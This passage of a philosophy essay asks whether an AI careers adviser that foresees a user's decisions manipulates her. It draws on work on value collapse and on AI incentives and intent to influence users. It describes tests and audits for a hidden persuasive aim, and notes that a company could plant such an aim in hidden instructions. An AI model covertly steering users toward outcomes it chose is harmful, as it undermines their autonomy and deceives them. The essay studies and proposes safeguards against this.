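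The example also shows that one person can be the more stable cause of another's action without manipulating them, although Tierney and Glick don't use it to make that point. The boss doesn't need to manipulate the assassin, because he can offer her money. Critics who call the AI's advice manipulative need a further claim about how it influences the woman, such as that it hides its aim or exploits a weakness.

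### White on control

In *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, White (2024) argues that "control" is the wrong word for what AI systems currently do to people. He is mainly concerned with targeted advertisements, recommendations and news feeds. He reconstructs what he calls the control argument from several critics' work. These critics assume that some stimuli capture people's attention automatically, so that they can't prevent it, and that online platforms capture attention in this way. They also assume that a sustained loss of control over one's attention is harmful, and conclude that the platforms are harmful because they reliably cause it.

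White replies that the argument wrongly assumes a strict division between attention that people direct voluntarily and attention that outside stimuli seize. Psychologists have found that past experience, emotions and motives also affect what people notice, and these fit on neither side. People can also learn to ignore things. White cites figures from Tim Hwang, a critic of online advertising, showing that 44% of people clicked on banner advertisements when they first appeared in 1994, compared with under 1% today. In a 2009 study, about 8% of users made 85% of all clicks, and most of the clicks came from loyal customers who would probably have bought the product anyway.

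These figures fit the disappointing results of personalisation in other experiments, and they are good evidence that ordinary online advertising doesn't control people. They are weaker evidence about advisers. The woman has chosen to give the AI her attention, so the AI doesn't have to capture it, and unlike a banner ad, it can respond when she hesitates. Familiarity might still protect her somewhat. After two hundred conversations that open with the same sympathetic question, she may start to skip it, though a sufficiently capable adviser would notice and try something else.

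White thinks automated influence harms people in a way that doesn't require control. He builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple measure replaces a richer value. For example, someone who wants to be healthy buys a fitness tracker and ends up caring about her daily step count instead. This can lead to value collapse, in which people stop noticing what the measure leaves out because they have no motive to look for it.

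Advice could have the same effect. Suppose the AI asked the woman every Friday to rate her job out of ten, and based its advice on the scores. She might come to care about the score and stop noticing things she never thought to include in it, such as how much she likes the people she has lunch with. The AI could harm her this way without foreseeing any of her decisions, and a paper questionnaire might do the same.

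### Aiming at a choice and foreseeing it

An adviser controls someone's decision only if she aims at a particular decision, and she can foresee a result without aiming at it. A dentist knows that drilling will hurt, but she doesn't drill to cause pain, and she will gladly use an anaesthetic. A physician may tell her patient about a drug's side effects even though she knows he will then refuse it. According to Deery and Nahmias, even Alfred Mele and Derk Pereboom, who developed the best-known versions of the argument about Manny, deny that predicting someone's action without intervening threatens free will in the way that manipulation supposedly does.

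The distinction supports the ordinariness objection. The AI may foresee that its answer will lead the woman to resign, but if it would have given the same answer had it expected her to stay, it isn't controlling her decision, however accurate its predictions are.

Critics can reply with their original argument that if an AI knows which decision each answer will lead to, it chooses the decision by choosing the answer, whatever its motives. Refusing to answer doesn't avoid the problem, because the AI could also foresee the decision that a refusal would lead to.

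This reply identifies something new about an adviser with near-perfect foresight. A human careers adviser usually doesn't know what her client will decide, so she can choose her words without choosing the decision. An adviser that foresees every result can't do this, so (4) isn't quite true of it, even if it has no aim of its own. This doesn't mean the adviser is manipulating anyone. But it needs some basis for choosing between answers that lead to different decisions, and whether its advice is acceptable will depend partly on that basis.

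The AI could choose the answer that would best help the woman deliberate, and give no weight to the decision it expected her to make. Human examiners sometimes manage something similar when they recognise a student's handwriting and know that a fail will cost him his place at university, but still mark the paper on its merits.

#### Testing for an aim

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers two concepts that help make this proposal more precise. In the paper's terms, an AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has an intent to influence them if its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective. A system can have the incentive without the intent, for instance because it had too little training to learn to act on the incentive.

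They also describe a way to hide such an incentive from a system. Its designers can train it using a deliberately inaccurate model of cause and effect, in which its outputs don't affect certain parts of the user's state. For career advice, designers might reward answers that improve the woman's understanding of her options, while treating her final decision as unaffected by them.

Carroll and colleagues suggest testing whether a system has an intent by checking whether it would adapt if its actions had different effects. In the job example, we could swap the effects of two openings, so that the one about savings made the woman resign and the one about sleep made her stay. An AI that wanted her to resign would switch to the opening about savings, while one that began with her sleep because this made her situation clearest would still begin there. By this test, Diana has an intent to get the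 wallet stolen, since she would change her plan whenever that was necessary to bring the theft about.

An auditor could try this with invented users. Two of them might have the same job, savings and health, but one reacts to financial worries by clinging to her salary and the other by making a dramatic change. If the AI opened differently with each, that alone wouldn't prove it had an aim, since different people may need different explanations. But if its choices led to resignation in case after case, an aim would be the most likely explanation.

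Such audits are worth doing because it is easy to give a model an aim. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) instructs a model to play a role like the prosecutor's and tells it that its utility is highest when the other party ends up believing an assigned claim. A company could put a similar sentence in the hidden instructions of a careers adviser.

#### Choosing by what helps

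The proposal has to deal with ties, because several answers may help the woman equally well but lead to different decisions. The AI could discuss both her savings and her sleep, but one has to come first, and in this example the order determines what she does. If the AI chose the order at random, nobody would be choosing her decision, though she might not like leaving her career to chance.

A better solution would be for the AI to tell her that she seems likely to stay if she thinks about money first and to leave if she thinks about her health first, and to suggest that she work through the question both ways. This resembles giving a patient both the survival rate and the death rate. It would also give her some of the knowledge that protected the judge. The AI has to use its prediction of her choice to do this, so it shouldn't ignore the prediction, only avoid preferring one of the choices.

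The AI also can't completely separate her understanding from her decision. If her pension rights will double in four months, learning this will probably lead her to stay until then. The AI can foresee that, and it should obviously tell her. But a model rewarded for changing her understanding could also learn to use those changes to steer her decision. Designers would use a causal diagram to prevent this, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear which variables and causal links belong in one.

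People also disagree about what helps someone deliberate. A developer might decide that good career advice starts with the finances, knowing that this will keep more people in their jobs. The critics' reply then applies to the developer, who has chosen the outcome by choosing the standard. But a general standard isn't aimed at any particular woman's decision, and the developer can publish it. Users who know that the AI always begins with money can make sure they also consider their health. They can't do that if it picks a different opening for each user without explaining why.

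The most serious difficulty is that an adviser sometimes ought to care about the result. If the AI foresaw that one of its honest answers would lead the woman to kill herself, it would be monstrous to give that answer just because it explained her situation best. The AI should be allowed to use its foresight to rule out some answers. Ruling out a catastrophe differs from steering her towards a particular choice, because she is still free to stay, resign or wait.

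Such an exception would have to be narrow. Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician also thought she was protecting her patients by keeping quiet about a risk. But those patients were entitled to choose a caesarean, just as the woman at the insurance company is entitled to resign without another job. Even when the danger is real, an adviser can usually do something other than withhold the truth. A physician with terrible news for a suicidal patient can wait until the morning, ask the patient's brother to come with him, and arrange for someone to stay with him afterwards.
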